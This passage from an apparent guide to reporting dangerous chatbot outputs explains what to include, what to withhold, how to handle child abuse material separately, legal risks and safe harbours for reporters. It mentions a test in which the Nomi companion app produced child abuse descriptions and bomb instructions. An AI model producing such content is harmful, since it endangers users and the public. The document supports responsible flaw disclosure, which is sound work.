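| Whether one plain question was enough, and how many attempts worked | To judge how easily others could get the same answer |
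| What the app should have done, such as refusing or giving a crisis line | To make clear what needs fixing |
| Who else has the report, and any plan to publish | To avoid duplicated work and set priorities |

It is better to list the cause of a dangerous answer as "unknown" than to guess. Reporters usually can't tell whether the answer came from the model's training or the app company's instructions, and a wrong theory can lead engineers to look in the wrong place. It also helps to ask the company to preserve the conversation. Companies used to have to keep material reported to the CyberTipline for only 90 days, and had often deleted it by the time police asked. Congress extended the period to a year in 2024, but that rule doesn't cover a chatbot's bomb instructions.

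The first message should leave out ingredients, quantities, steps and the exact wording of the question. The company needs the wording to repair the app, and a weapons specialist needs the answer to judge it, but an app store reviewer probably needs neither. Reporters should also remove other people's names and messages, and shouldn't check the instructions by pasting them into another chatbot, because every extra copy could leak.

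### When the evidence is illegal

Child sexual abuse material needs different treatment because possessing it can be an offence whatever the reason, and so can sending it to someone who might fix the problem. If a user answers yes to FLARE-AI's question about such material, the form blocks the report and directs them to the appropriate authorities. Of the 12 systems surveyed, only the AI Incident Database offered any guidance on it.

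Child-safety experts recommended filing two reports in these cases. The first would contain the detailed evidence and go to NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that deals with such material, following the recipient's instructions. The second would go to the AI developers and identify the model that had the problem, without including any of the material.

Ciriello's test of Nomi produced both descriptions of child abuse and instructions for a bomb. Someone in his position should report the bomb instructions separately, because the block could delay both if they were reported together. They shouldn't attach the whole conversation to either report unless an authority entitled to receive it asks for it.

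The law on weapons instructions varies more. In Britain, a person may need a reasonable excuse even to keep a screenshot. In the United States, privately sending the instructions to a company or regulator to stop the app from producing them is unlikely to be a crime. Posting them online to shame the company would be much harder to defend, and would be dangerous even where it is legal.

### What protection reporters have

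People who report AI flaws have little legal protection. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* lists this among the main obstacles to finding flaws and recommends that developers offer safe harbours, which are promises not to take action against people who test a product in good faith and report their findings responsibly. American copyright law has some exemptions for security research, but they mainly cover bypassing technical locks and would do little to protect someone who asked a chatbot about explosives.

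A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. If the five people behind the companion app promised not to sue, the model supplier could still sue and a prosecutor could still bring charges. The promise would still be worth having, and they could publish it on their website at no cost, beside a working address for reports.

People inside AI companies have a better option in Europe. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a whistleblowing channel that accepts anonymous reports and has its own staff to receive them, according to AIWI's *Engagement and Advocacy*. The channel is less suited to customers who want to report a dangerous output using screenshots.

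A user can report anonymously through FLARE-AI, but the exact time and conversation number that help a company find a dangerous answer also let it identify the user's account. A user who worries that the company will close their account, or do something worse, could give those details to a regulator and leave them out of the copy sent to the company.
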